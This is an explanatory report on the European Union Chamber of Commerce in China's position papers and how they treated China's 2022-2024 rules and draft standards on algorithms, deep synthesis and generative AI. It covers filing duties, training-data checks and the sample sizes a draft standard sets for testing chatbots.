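# The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's position papers on China's generative AI rules

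## The Chamber, its Position Paper and the AI rules it faced in 2023

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (European Chamber) is an association of European companies that do business in China. Fifty-one companies founded it in 2000, and members' fees fund it. By 2023 it had more than 1,700 members and worked in nine cities, according to its *European Business in China Position Paper 2023/2024* (2023). It says the European Commission and the Chinese authorities both recognise it as the official voice of European business in the country.

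The Chamber's main publication is the Position Paper, a yearly book of recommendations to the Chinese authorities. Between January 2022 and July 2023, those authorities issued three sets of rules on artificial intelligence, the last on generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. The Chamber's Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Working Group and its Cybersecurity Sub-working Group deal with this field. Their requests in 2023 were mostly about market access and data, but their members now also had to deal with AI rules.

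### How the Position Paper comes about

The 2023/2024 edition contains 1,058 recommendations, which the European Chamber compiled over nine months through 48 working groups, sub-working groups, desks and fora. A group's chapter consists of a few key recommendations, each presented as a concern, an assessment and a list of requests. An icon shows how many years the group has been making the same recommendation. The groups worked with information from January to August 2023, so they could mention the final generative AI rules, which were published in July.

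Drafting starts in spring. The European Chamber (2023) called the members of both groups to a closed-door meeting on 27 March 2023, two weeks before the first draft of the generative AI rules appeared, to elect chairs and discuss the coming paper. Under the terms in the following year's invitation, *Joint ICT Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub Working Group Meeting* (European Chamber, 2024), the chairs lead the drafting and present the main messages to Chinese and European officials. If several candidates want the same post, each company has one vote.

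In 2017, at least, individual recommendations had their own authors, and the European Chamber (2017) put the appointment of these "lead pens" on the agenda of its spring meeting. In the same notice, it described the Position Paper as its key lobbying document, useful in policy work and bilateral discussions. So the recommendations address Chinese regulators, but European officials also read them and can raise them in their own talks with Beijing.

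The ICT group dates from 2001 and brings together large European telecoms vendors, service providers and digital content providers. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group* page also lists consulting firms. The cybersecurity group followed in February 2016, as Chinese security law grew. It works across industries, and the European Chamber's *Cybersecurity (Sub-working Group)* page mentions lobbying on the spread of security rules into banking and insurance. In 2023 the candidates to chair the ICT group came from Nokia, Detecon Consulting, Giesecke+Devrient and TekID, and those for the cybersecurity group came from the chipmaker Infineon, the law firm Reed Smith and KPMG. These companies are not known for running chatbots for the Chinese public, and most of them probably dealt with the AI rules as users of the technology, or as suppliers or advisers to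 others.

### Three rules in eighteen months

All three rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and data, acting with other ministries.

The algorithm recommendation provisions, published on 4 January 2022 and in force from 1 March, cover software that decides what a user sees, such as a news feed. They give users the right to switch recommendations off. They also created the algorithm filing, a duty to register details of an algorithm with the CAC. The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", in the European Chamber's translation, which roughly means services that can sway what people think or bring them to act together. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, traces this concern to episodes like that of Toutiao, a news app that disappeared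 from Chinese app stores for a time in 2018 over inappropriate content, which its owner, ByteDance, blamed on the algorithm.

"Deep synthesis" is the official Chinese term for deepfakes, but it also covers generated text and virtual scenes. The deep synthesis provisions, published on 11 December 2022 and in force from 10 January 2023, require providers to label such content, file their algorithms and assess safety.

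After ChatGPT's release, the CAC published a draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023. On 13 July, the CAC and six other government bodies published the final Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The Interim Measures take the labelling duty from the deep synthesis provisions and the filing procedure from the algorithm provisions, so a company with a chatbot has to read all three.

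### What a provider does before launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, cover services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are not covered. Selling access to a model through a programming interface (API) counts as providing a service.

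The Interim Measures do not define "the public". Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, had noted the same problem in the April draft. They asked about a service licensed to one private company for in-house use, one open only to certain public institutions, and an open-source model that anybody can download. The July measures settle the in-house case, at least for the company using the tool, but leave the other two open.

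If the service does reach the public, the provider must decide whether it can shape opinion or mobilise people, because Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services that can. There is no numerical threshold, such as a number of users. The same phrase appears in the title of a set of assessment provisions from 2018. According to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, those provisions target public forums, live streaming and similar services. A general chatbot is not much like a forum, but anyone can use it to discuss anything, so its operator would be rash to assume that it is exempt.

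The 2018 provisions let a provider carry out the security assessment itself or hire a third party. The assessment covers, among other things, how the provider verifies users' identities, protects personal information and reviews content. The April draft required the provider to submit the assessment to the CAC under those provisions, while Article 17 of the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, did not publish detailed requirements for this assessment until 2024. Lawyers whom Zhang cites found the review notably stricter than the usual assessment of an online service and said that providers had to supply detailed information and allow considerable time.

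This is separate from the data export assessment, in which the CAC reviews a company's transfer of important data or large amounts of personal data out of China. A company may face one, both or neither.

The algorithm filing also goes to the CAC, through a dedicated filing system. The provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to display publicly. The provider must update these details within ten working days of any change.

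In practice, a company must also file the generative AI service itself, separately from its algorithm. Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not mention this third procedure and gives no list of documents or timetable for it, so a company relying on the Measures alone would not know to prepare for it.

Whether this amounts to a licence is debatable. The April draft required the assessment and the filing "before" a service launched, but Article 17 omits that word. Zhang still reads the article as a pre-launch condition, and calls it a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed. Under Article 23, providers must also obtain any permit that other laws require. For many online services this means a value-added telecoms licence, which comes with limits on foreign ownership.

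### From the April draft to the July text

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is a full translation of the April draft, so readers can compare it with the final text article by article.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every generative AI service for the public | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
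| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Unlawful content | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it, correct the model (no deadline), and report to the authorities |
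| Users' identity | Provider must require real identity information | No such clause; provider signs an agreement with registered users |
| Users' data | No profiling based on what users type | No unnecessary collection; no clause on profiling |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Services from abroad; foreign investment | No clause | Authorities may act against non-compliant foreign services; investors must follow foreign investment law |

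The change on training data probably mattered most to anyone building a model. Companies train models on text from the open internet, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. Sun and Zeng reported that Chinese industry representatives and lawyers had questioned whether the draft's standard was technically feasible. A company can meet a duty to take effective measures, and can document that it has done so. Both texts, however, forbid copyright infringement in the training data.

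The difference in scope may be smaller than it looks in English. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also the provision of services to the public. Sun and Zeng considered this reading misleading and argued that, in the Chinese, the rule applies only where services are provided to the public. If they are right, the draft never covered purely internal tools. Even so, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, that the explicit exemption eased the concerns of many companies that wanted generative AI for their own office work.

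The final text is stricter than the draft in some respects. The duty to report unlawful content to the authorities is new, as are both clauses in the last row of the table, which directly affect European companies. The real-name duty may have survived in substance, because the draft only repeated a requirement of the Cybersecurity Law. Hardware suppliers could easily miss another small change. The draft encouraged companies to give priority to "secure and reliable" software, tools, computing and data resources, while the final text drops the priority but adds chips to the list. In its 2023/2024 paper, the European Chamber observed that similar wording in the rules on critical infrastructure often leads public buyers to favour Chinese products, though it did not make that point about AI.

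Most commentators still thought the rules had been clearly relaxed. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, described a sharp turn from control towards innovation. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the fines and the power to terminate a service were gone, which left suspension as the heaviest sanction where no other law applies.

It is harder to say who brought this about. Comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China approved the measures only 13 days later, on 23 May, according to the notice that opens its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). PwC and the Han Kun lawyers both credit public feedback in general. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars had made a proposal that closely matches the outcome, asking for the security assessment to apply only to services that really can shape opinion or mobilise people.

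No record has turned up of the European Chamber commenting on the April draft. The Chamber often posts a notice when it comments on a rule, as it did for the cybersecurity review rules, in its *Comments to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) on the Cybersecurity Review* (2021), and for data exports, in its *Comments to CAC on Provisions on Regulating and Promoting Cross-border Data Flows* (2023). It may have sent something on generative AI without announcing it, but there is no basis for crediting it with the July changes. To explain the new rules to its members that summer, the European Chamber (2023) invited a director from a Chinese government-affiliated research institute and a partner in a Chinese law firm to a seminar. It warned in the seminar invitation that companies bringing AI into their business also had to comply with broader data protection law.

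### One manufacturer, two uses

A European pump maker's subsidiary in China might give its staff a language model that translates manuals and drafts maintenance reports, and that nobody outside the company can use. The exemption in Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers this case, so the subsidiary needs no security assessment or algorithm filing under the Measures and no complaints portal. It must still handle its employees' personal information lawfully. If what they type is sent to a server in Europe, the data export rules also apply, and the kind and amount of data determine whether the subsidiary needs a data export assessment. The exemption is less certain if the company opens the tool to independent dealers, who are not its staff but are hardly the general public either.

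If the same company puts a chatbot on its Chinese website to answer customers' questions, it becomes a provider, even if it rents the model from somebody else, because the definition covers anyone who uses the technology to offer the service. Under Article 9, it bears the responsibility of a content producer for what the chatbot writes. It must protect what customers type, label generated images and video, handle complaints, and stop and report unlawful content. These duties apply even if the chatbot has no influence on public opinion.

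Whether the company also needs the security assessment and the filings depends on that influence. If the bot answers only questions about pump seals, the company has a good argument that it cannot mobilise anybody. The argument is weaker if the underlying model will also discuss the news on request, so a narrow technical design helps the legal case. The company would still be wise to ask the CAC before launch and to check whether the website needs a value-added telecoms licence. Running the chatbot from Europe would not avoid the problem, because under Article 20 the CAC can have other authorities take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

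## What the 2023/2024 paper said and left out

The European Chamber's 2023/2024 Position Paper covers China's AI rules in one paragraph, under the heading "Emerging Technologies" in the Cybersecurity Sub-working Group's chapter. The Chamber described the three rules there without criticising them. It made no AI-specific recommendations in that chapter or in the ICT Working Group's chapter. Both chapters contain general requests about filings, standards, national security and licences that could help a company offering AI in China. The Chamber did not link any of these requests to AI, so their relevance to AI is inferred from the wording.

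### One paragraph on three rules

The AI paragraph appears in "Recent Developments", the part of each chapter that lists new laws before the recommendations. On the algorithm recommendation provisions, the European Chamber mentions only the filing duty for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. On deep synthesis, it lists labelling, algorithm filing and safety assessment. It then notes that the Interim Measures encourage generative AI services but also impose obligations on providers, including security assessments, algorithm filings and better training data.

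The last sentence is a little misleading because it omits that the assessment and the filing apply only to services with influence on public opinion. A member who read only this chapter might conclude that every customer-service chatbot needs both. The paragraph also leaves out the exemption for in-house tools, probably the most useful part of the Interim Measures for many members.

In the same list, the sub-working group is less neutral about other rules. For example, it calls the cybersecurity review of network products "an opaque process", but makes no such remark about AI.

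The ICT chapter does not mention the three AI rules. AI comes up there only in a summary of a December 2022 plan to expand domestic demand, as one of several industries the Chinese leadership wants to develop faster.

### Whether there was time

The Chamber stopped taking input for the paper only weeks after the Interim Measures appeared. The paper's footnotes give 3 August as the date the final text was consulted, and 19 May for the two older AI rules. The sentence on generative AI was therefore probably added late, and companies would have had little time to agree on a request.

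But lateness cannot be the whole explanation. On 3 July, ten days before the Interim Measures, the CAC published a longer catalogue of cybersecurity products that need mandatory certification, with 34 categories instead of 11. The sub-working group still discussed this catalogue in its first key recommendation and asked regulators to limit mandatory certification to what is absolutely necessary. The ICT group did the same for draft cryptography rules dated 9 June. The algorithm recommendation provisions had been public for a year and a half and the deep synthesis provisions for eight months, but neither led to a request. The chapter also does not mention the April draft on generative AI, although the draft was available, as was English commentary such as Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023), which identified data protection, bias and the quality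 of training data as issues.

One likely reason is that certification and cryptography were already on the groups' agenda, so they could add new rules to an existing argument, while AI would have needed a new one. The members also had larger worries. For a company like Nokia, a filing duty for chatbots was a small matter compared with losing market share in 5G mobile networks, the subject of the ICT group's first key recommendation. European vendors' share of the Chinese market had fallen from around 30 per cent under 4G to 2.9 per cent by the end of 2021, while Chinese vendors held more than 30 per cent of the EU's 5G market.

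The Chamber gives no reason for its silence, which does not amount to approval. It knew about the Interim Measures, since it sent out an invitation to a seminar on them, *Hybrid Cybersecurity Compliance Series XIII AI Regulation and Data Protection Chinese Language* (2023), before they took effect.

### Filings, guidelines and consultation

The sub-working group asked for "a central point of contact for all filing and reporting activities". It reasoned that the CAC sets the general rules for sending data abroad, but the regulators of industries such as cars, healthcare and IT ask for similar filings, assessments and reports. The European Chamber complained that a growing number of agencies, including the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), had a role in data protection, with overlapping or unclear responsibilities. It also worried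 that a company reporting one security incident to several authorities might get conflicting demands from them.

An AI provider has a similar problem, but a single contact point would solve less of it. All three of those agencies are among the seven that issued the Interim Measures, according to the European Chamber's seminar invitation. But the algorithm filing and the security assessment both go to the CAC, so the provider already has one main regulator for them. It would gain more if the CAC accepted one set of documents for several procedures. The Chamber's request does not quite cover this, because the Chamber objects to similar submissions to *different* regulators. Granting the request would help more with a chatbot that also needs a value-added telecoms licence, which the MIIT handles.

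The group also asked regulators to review their security rules and issue "unambiguous implementation guidelines". Its examples included "important data", which triggers the data export assessment even though regulators had not finished defining the term. The group wanted a narrow definition, and a grace period after any list of important data was published before it was enforced. Clarity was a theme of the whole Position Paper that year, and Caixin's *European Chamber Calls for ‘Clearer’ Legislation, Less ‘Erratic’ Policymaking From Beijing* (2023) led with ambiguous laws and sudden policy changes.

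This request fits the generative AI rules well. The rules don't define "public" or set a threshold for influence on opinion. The Chamber could have cited both gaps as examples, but it cited neither.

In the same key recommendation, the sub-working group also called for proper public consultation whenever regulators introduce new legal obligations or a new text conflicts significantly with an earlier draft. It was thinking mainly of a long-delayed regulation on grading networks by security level. By this standard, the CAC should arguably have held a second consultation on generative AI, since the July text added duties to the April draft, but it approved the measures too quickly to leave any real time for one.

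### Proportionate rules and the cost of a second IT system

The group asked that security rules be "appropriate and commensurate with the risk". Its main example was the data export assessment. Under the rules in force in 2023, whose thresholds the CAC has since relaxed, a company needed the assessment to send data abroad if any of the following applied:

- the data included important data;
- the company handled personal information on more than one million people;
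- since 1 January of the previous year, it had sent abroad personal information on more than 100,000 people;
- in the same period, it had sent abroad sensitive personal information on more than 10,000 people.

Operators of critical infrastructure also needed the assessment. The European Chamber considered these thresholds easy to reach. A retailer with a million loyalty-card holders would need the assessment even if it exported only a few customer records. A manufacturer that sent the bank details of 11,000 Chinese employees to its head office for payroll would also need one, because financial account data count as sensitive.

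A company above the thresholds could not use the two lighter procedures, a standard contract filed with the regulator and a certification. The sub-working group wanted companies to be free to choose among all three procedures. It also worried that regulators might consider a transfer "necessary" only if the business could not operate without it, or if no Chinese supplier could replace the foreign one, a test it argued would be too strict. It suggested that the authorities publish their opinion of each foreign country's data protection law. That part of the assessment is the same for every company, so there is little sense in each one repeating it.

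A company that fears failing the assessment may decide to keep its data in China. The Chamber said this involves extra servers, custom-built interfaces that synchronise the Chinese system with the global one, staff to run it all, and sometimes changes to production processes. It did not estimate the cost. Its closest figure, announced in June, is that nearly three quarters of respondents to its yearly Business Confidence Survey had localised their IT and data storage (European Chamber, 2023). The Chamber described this separation from headquarters as mainly a way to manage risk, so the export rules are probably only part of the cause.

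None of this is about AI, but the pump maker's in-house language model could raise the same problem if it ran on a server in Europe. The company could keep its employees' prompts in China by installing a separate model there, but that would be the kind of duplicate system the Chamber complained about.

The principle of proportionality could also apply to the AI rules themselves. A provider could cite it to argue that a chatbot for spare parts should be regulated more lightly than a general assistant. The Chamber's wording broadly supports that argument but contains no criteria for deciding which products should qualify.

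### The reach of national security

Both groups asked the authorities to define "national security" narrowly, and the cybersecurity group also asked them to distinguish it clearly from "commercial security". The term triggers two kinds of review, one of which covers foreign investment in important IT and internet products and services. The European Chamber found the scope of this review so unclear that investors have to consult the authorities in advance, and may have to hand over confidential documents to do so.

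The other is the cybersecurity review, which applies when an operator of critical infrastructure buys network products or services that may affect national security. Reviewers look at political, diplomatic and trade factors as well as technical ones. In May 2023, the CAC announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed this review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

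The ICT group also said that officials pass targets for "secure and controllable" technology to state-owned enterprises and industry alliances, sometimes only verbally. It said it knew of Chinese customers that had kept European companies out of tenders because of their nationality, and that such methods could get around World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade.

A European company could face these problems if it sold AI software to a Chinese power grid or bought a stake in a Chinese model developer. A narrower definition would make both easier. It would do little to help a company that only runs a public chatbot, whose main duties under the Interim Measures concern content, training data and users.

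### Who writes the standards, and who must follow them

TC260's cryptography working group long admitted no foreign companies. By 2023 it had admitted two foreign-invested enterprises, a step the ICT group called "a goodwill gesture", but other applications were still pending. A separate industry committee for cryptography was also closed to foreign companies. The ICT group argued that European companies have to follow the same standards as everyone else and should have equal access to the bodies that write them.

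The Chamber's Standards and Conformity Assessment Working Group, which covers standards in all industries, was more positive. It reported that outright refusals now happen only in a few fields, such as cryptography, but that members still face indirect barriers. For example, tenders for local standards projects often require staff with senior professional titles, which experienced employees of foreign companies may not hold. It wanted foreign companies to be able to lead the drafting of standards and run the secretariats of technical committees.

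TC260 also drafts the security standards for generative AI, but the figure of two companies covers only its cryptography group. The European Chamber gives no figure for the rest of TC260, so the two companies are not a measure of foreign influence on the generative AI standards.

The ICT group also asked that voluntary standards and certification stay voluntary. Its best example is the eSIM, a chip that replaces the plastic SIM card in a phone or a car. By January 2023, one of China's large mobile operators required new eSIM products to contain only encryption algorithms certified by the Chinese authorities, and two others were considering the same. No law made the certification compulsory, but in practice the operator's requirement shut out international chipmakers, because none had yet obtained a certificate for a security chip. Chinese chipmakers did not face this barrier in Europe, where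 one got a high-level security certificate within three months of applying.

The standards group found a similar pattern among inspectors, who often check products against recommended national standards (those marked GB/T), especially at provincial level and below. It asked the authorities to stop doing this or, if they must enforce a recommended standard, to at least announce it in the same way as a mandatory one and give companies time to adapt.

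This is probably the general request most relevant to AI. The Interim Measures require providers to take "effective measures" to improve training data, and officials need a benchmark for judging whether they have. A recommended standard is the obvious choice, and a provider that wants to pass its security assessment could hardly ignore it. In the summer of 2023 this was still a future risk, because TC260 had not yet published detailed requirements for the assessment.

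### A licence that few foreign companies hold

In December 2022, foreign-invested enterprises made up 4.04 per cent of the value-added telecoms operators licensed by the MIIT, according to a figure the European Chamber took from the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communication Technology. According to the ICT group, only companies with less than 50 per cent foreign investment can generally apply for a licence, except in a few services such as e-commerce and call centres.

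Members were most interested in the category "internet resource coordination", which covers much of cloud computing. Software rented online has no clear category of its own, so whether it needs a licence depends on what it does. The group asked China to shorten the list of sectors that limit foreign investment, and to open several kinds of licence to foreign-invested enterprises, including licences for cloud, information services and online data processing. China has since opened some of these licences in pilot areas.

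Companies usually sell access to an AI model much as they sell other cloud software, through a website or a programming interface. A European company trying to do this in China might therefore fail to get a telecoms licence before it reached the algorithm filing. Wider access to licences would probably help such a company more than any change to the AI rules. It would matter less to a manufacturer that puts a chatbot on its own website, if the site needs no licence.

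The 4.04 per cent is a share of licence holders, not of revenue, and the chapter does not include figures for how many foreign companies applied or were refused. The ownership limits surely keep the share down, but the figure cannot show by how much.

### What the survey figures measure

The ICT group supported its case with the 2023 Business Confidence Survey, in which 62 per cent of respondents said they had missed business opportunities in 2022 because of market access restrictions or regulatory barriers, the highest share on record. Half expected more regulatory obstacles over the next five years, and 39 per cent expected the rules on critical infrastructure to harm them. In its June announcement, the European Chamber added that 64 per cent said doing business in China had become harder over the past year, also a record.

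These figures show that members were unhappy with regulation in general, but they can't show the effect of the generative AI rules, because the Chamber published the survey on 21 June, three weeks before the final Interim Measures came out. The Chamber doesn't link any of its other figures to AI either, including those on data exports, telecoms licences and seats in TC260.

### AI in the other chapters

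Three other working groups cover subjects close to AI. The standards group does not mention the AI rules and notes only that China's standards authority planned to do more on emerging technology.

The Intellectual Property Rights Working Group does not mention the Interim Measures either, although they forbid copyright infringement in training data. Its requests are about patents, trademarks, court procedure, counterfeit goods and trade secrets. It wants the CAC to do more about counterfeits, including setting up a monitoring system to find fake products online and have them removed quickly.

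The Research and Development Working Group came closest to making a request about AI. It wrote that Chinese policies such as the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan had sped up the development of AI and big data, but that foreign companies could take only a limited part in such projects. It asked the government to publish a list of open databases that foreign companies may use and to clarify whether they may set up their own public databases. Both would help a company looking for Chinese training data, though the European Chamber presents them as help for digital innovation in general. The group also argued that new technologies such as biotechnology and AI need a patent system that can respond quickly, and it wanted the government to consult companies and universities on new policies. It did not discuss the CAC's rules for AI services.

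## The 2024 comments on AI standards and the 2024/2025 paper

On 31 May 2024, the European Chamber's ICT Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-working Group sent TC260 comments on two draft national standards for generative AI. One covered the security of training data, and the other covered data labelling, in which people mark up examples for a model to learn from. This is the Chamber's most direct known intervention on China's AI rules, which the cybersecurity group had only described a year earlier.

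Data labelling is different from the labels that tell viewers a picture is AI-generated, for which TC260 was preparing a separate, mandatory standard. SESEC's *Observation on TC260 2nd Meeting Week in 2024* (2025) lists faster release of that standard among the committee's priorities.

### What is public about the comments

The two groups commented on five TC260 drafts that day, according to the European Chamber's *Advocacy Actions*, a running list of its lobbying work. The other three concerned the transfer of personal information at an individual's request, disaster recovery for information systems, and the operation and maintenance of network security. The list gives all five the same summary: members "made recommendations on inconsistencies and unclear guidelines in the draft".

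The sentence fits a disaster recovery standard equally well, so it reveals little about AI. It does not identify the clauses that bothered the members or make clear whether they wanted lower thresholds or only clearer wording. The complaint about unclear guidance resembles the sub-working group's 2023 request for unambiguous implementation guidelines, so the groups may have applied an old argument to new texts.

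The groups were also familiar with standards. An engineer can correct the numbered clauses of a draft standard, and a company can point out a contradiction between two clauses without taking a position on Chinese content control. That may be why the groups commented on the draft standards after making no request about the Interim Measures.

Data exports remained a priority, and the Chamber's Shanghai chapter discussed them in person with a Ministry of Commerce delegation on the same day. In July, representatives of both groups met the new head of digital policies at the EU Delegation. The European Chamber reported the meeting but not its topics. The groups' next known comments, in August, were about a national online identity service and the rules for radar equipment.

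### What TC260 wanted from training data

TC260 had a third, broader draft open for comment at the time, dated 17 May 2024. It covers training data and labelling as well as the finished model and the running of the service. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). There is no known record of the Chamber commenting on this draft, and the two it did comment on may differ in detail. But this draft, which includes figures, is a good guide to what TC260 expected of providers that spring.

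The draft lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight fall under "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, including copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are badly wrong answers and useless answers in sensitive uses like medical information.

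Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a provider must assess it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the data is "illegal and unhealthy". This mainly means data with any of the risks in the first four groups. After collection, the provider must check the data again and may not train on them if the share is above 5 per cent. The draft does not give a sample size for either check or specify whether the 5 per cent refers to pages, sentences or volume of text. These details could determine whether a provider may use a long web forum with a few offending threads.

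The draft requires several sources for each language and each type of data. A provider that uses foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must "reasonably" match it with data from mainland China. The draft gives no ratio, so a European company whose model was trained mostly on English and German text could not tell whether a tenth or half of its data had to come from mainland China.

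The provider must also be able to prove where all its training data came from. It needs a licence for open-source data, collection records for data it gathered itself, and a contract with supporting evidence for data it bought. It may not take pages whose owners have blocked automated collection, and it may train on what users type only with a record of their authorisation.

It then filters all the data using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) or human spot checks. It must check the data for intellectual property infringement and exclude any infringing material. Using personal information requires the consent of the people concerned, and using sensitive personal information requires separate consent from each of them, which would be very hard to get for text from the open web.

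Most of the draft's labelling rules concern staff. The provider must train and examine its labellers itself and retest them regularly, and nobody may both label and review within the same task. The draft distinguishes functional labelling, which trains the model to perform its function, from safety labelling, which marks risky content. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label.

For functional labelling, people check only a sample from each batch. If they find mistakes, the labellers redo the work. If they find unlawful content, the provider must discard the whole batch. The draft sets no batch size, so providers have good reason to keep batches small.

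One clause on hardware could also matter to European suppliers. It requires providers to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power, especially whether supply is continuous and stable. A chip whose export a foreign government could stop would probably do badly in such an assessment, although the draft does not require providers to buy Chinese products.

### Keyword lists and test questions

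Before checking its data and its model, the provider has to build tools, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the provider can choose the other 7,500.

The provider also writes at least 2,000 test questions meant to bring out bad answers. They must cover all 31 risks, with 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. That adds up to 1,130 questions, and the provider again decides how to fill the rest.

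Two further lists test when the model refuses to answer. One contains at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the other at least 500 it should answer. The second list is meant to detect models that refuse every question about China as a precaution. It must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. Under the draft's main text, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce unlawful content.

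If the three sets of questions do not overlap, the provider needs at least 3,000 questions, and it must update them every month.

The provider of a specialised model can drop subjects unrelated to its field from the list of questions to answer, but it must then add them to the list of questions to refuse. For example, a pump maker's chatbot would not have to discuss Chinese history, but if the company followed the draft, it would have to show that the chatbot refuses to do so.

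### The test for one model

Suppose a company trains a text model on ten million documents and uses the smallest samples the draft allows. It would have to pass these checks:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 documents | 96% free of all 31 risks | 160 |
| Training data, screened by software | 1,000,000 documents (10%) | 98% free of all 31 risks | 20,000 |
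| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, screened by keyword | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, screened by classification model | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

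The model would produce 3,600 answers. The draft does not rule out the company using the same thousand questions for all three content checks, in which case the model would produce 1,600.

At two minutes per item, one person would need a little over four 40-hour weeks to read 5,000 documents and answers, which is manageable for a company that can afford to train a model. Writing the questions, keeping the lists current and labelling the data would probably cost more. The work also recurs, because the provider has to organise a new in-house assessment after every important update of the model.

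The pass marks are a little harder to meet than they look. A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent of bad questions would, by chance, fail a 300-question test more than 40 per cent of the time. A model that refuses 97 per cent would fail only about 2 per cent of the time. A sensible provider would therefore aim well above the minimum or use a larger sample. The draft does not specify whether a provider that fails may draw another 300 questions.

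Reviewers also probably cannot check for all 31 risks by reading. A reviewer will recognise an insult or a call to violence, but is unlikely to know that a technical description contains somebody's trade secret. Two companies with similar data could report different pass rates because one had better-informed reviewers.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a condition

TC260 drafted this text as a recommended national standard, which makes it voluntary. All the figures in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference", so they are formally optional even within the standard. The 5 per cent limit on sources, however, is a firm requirement in the main text.

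In practice, a provider that needs to pass the security assessment has little choice but to follow the draft standard, because the Interim Measures set no pass mark of their own. Under its opening clause, the draft applies to providers carrying out safety assessments and also serves as a reference for the responsible authority. The company would therefore use the same standard to write its report as the official would use to review it.

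A company could still propose its own method, such as a test with 200 refusal questions because its chatbot covers only one subject. It would then have to persuade an official whose reference text gives 300 as the number. Even if it succeeded, the discussion might delay the launch by weeks, so most companies would write the extra 100 questions.

The official can ask for the evidence during the separate filing for generative AI services. Products without generative functions need only the algorithm filing, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide not connected to the European Chamber.

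The Chamber had objected to this pattern in 2023, though not in connection with AI.

Figures like these partly help companies that want certainty, because planning for a sample of 4,000 documents and a pass mark of 96 per cent is easier than guessing what the Interim Measures mean by "effective measures". Gong wrote in *China TMT*, a law firm's review of the year, that China's new AI policies and standards in 2024 gave clear direction for using the technology across industries. The Chamber's members evidently found the two drafts they commented on less clear. The May draft supports both views, since it is precise about samples but vague about how to measure the 5 per cent and about the mix of foreign and Chinese data.

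The standard only partly meets the sub-working group's 2023 request for proportionality. The number of staff who monitor a service should match its size, and the automated check grows with the amount of data. But the minimum numbers of keywords and test questions are the same for a national chatbot and a service with a few thousand users.

### The Position Paper of September 2024

The Chamber published its 2024/2025 Position Paper on 11 September 2024, after six months of work by 50 groups (European Chamber launch notice, *European Business in China Position Paper 2024/2025*, 2024). It contains 1,043 recommendations, including 19 for the EU and European companies rather than the Chinese authorities. Its main complaint was about unkept promises. China's cabinet, the State Council, had announced 24 measures to attract foreign investment in August 2023, but the European Chamber (2024) found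 only limited progress since.

The European Chamber released at least one working group's chapter, the *Research and Development Working Group Position Paper 2024/2025* (2024), separately in English and Chinese. No readable copy of the ICT or cybersecurity chapter has been found, so those chapters' positions on generative AI, algorithm filing and TC260 that year cannot be confirmed.

The blog post *European Union Chamber of Commerce in China Position Paper 2024/2025* (2024) reproduces the executive summary, which does not mention AI. This is weak evidence that the chapters don't mention it either, because the summary condenses more than a thousand recommendations into a few pages and would be unlikely to include a request about test questions for chatbots.

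The summary is more positive about digital rules than the 2023 cybersecurity chapter was. It credits regulators with "some initial momentum", mainly because the CAC had revised the rules on data exports in March 2024. It asks the authorities to define "important data" and "sensitive personal information" narrowly and precisely, and to bring the cyber rules for individual industries into line with the revised export rules. Elsewhere it asks that security policies be proportionate to the risk. The requests for a narrow definition of important data and for proportionality carry over from 2023, and the request about industry rules continues an old complaint.

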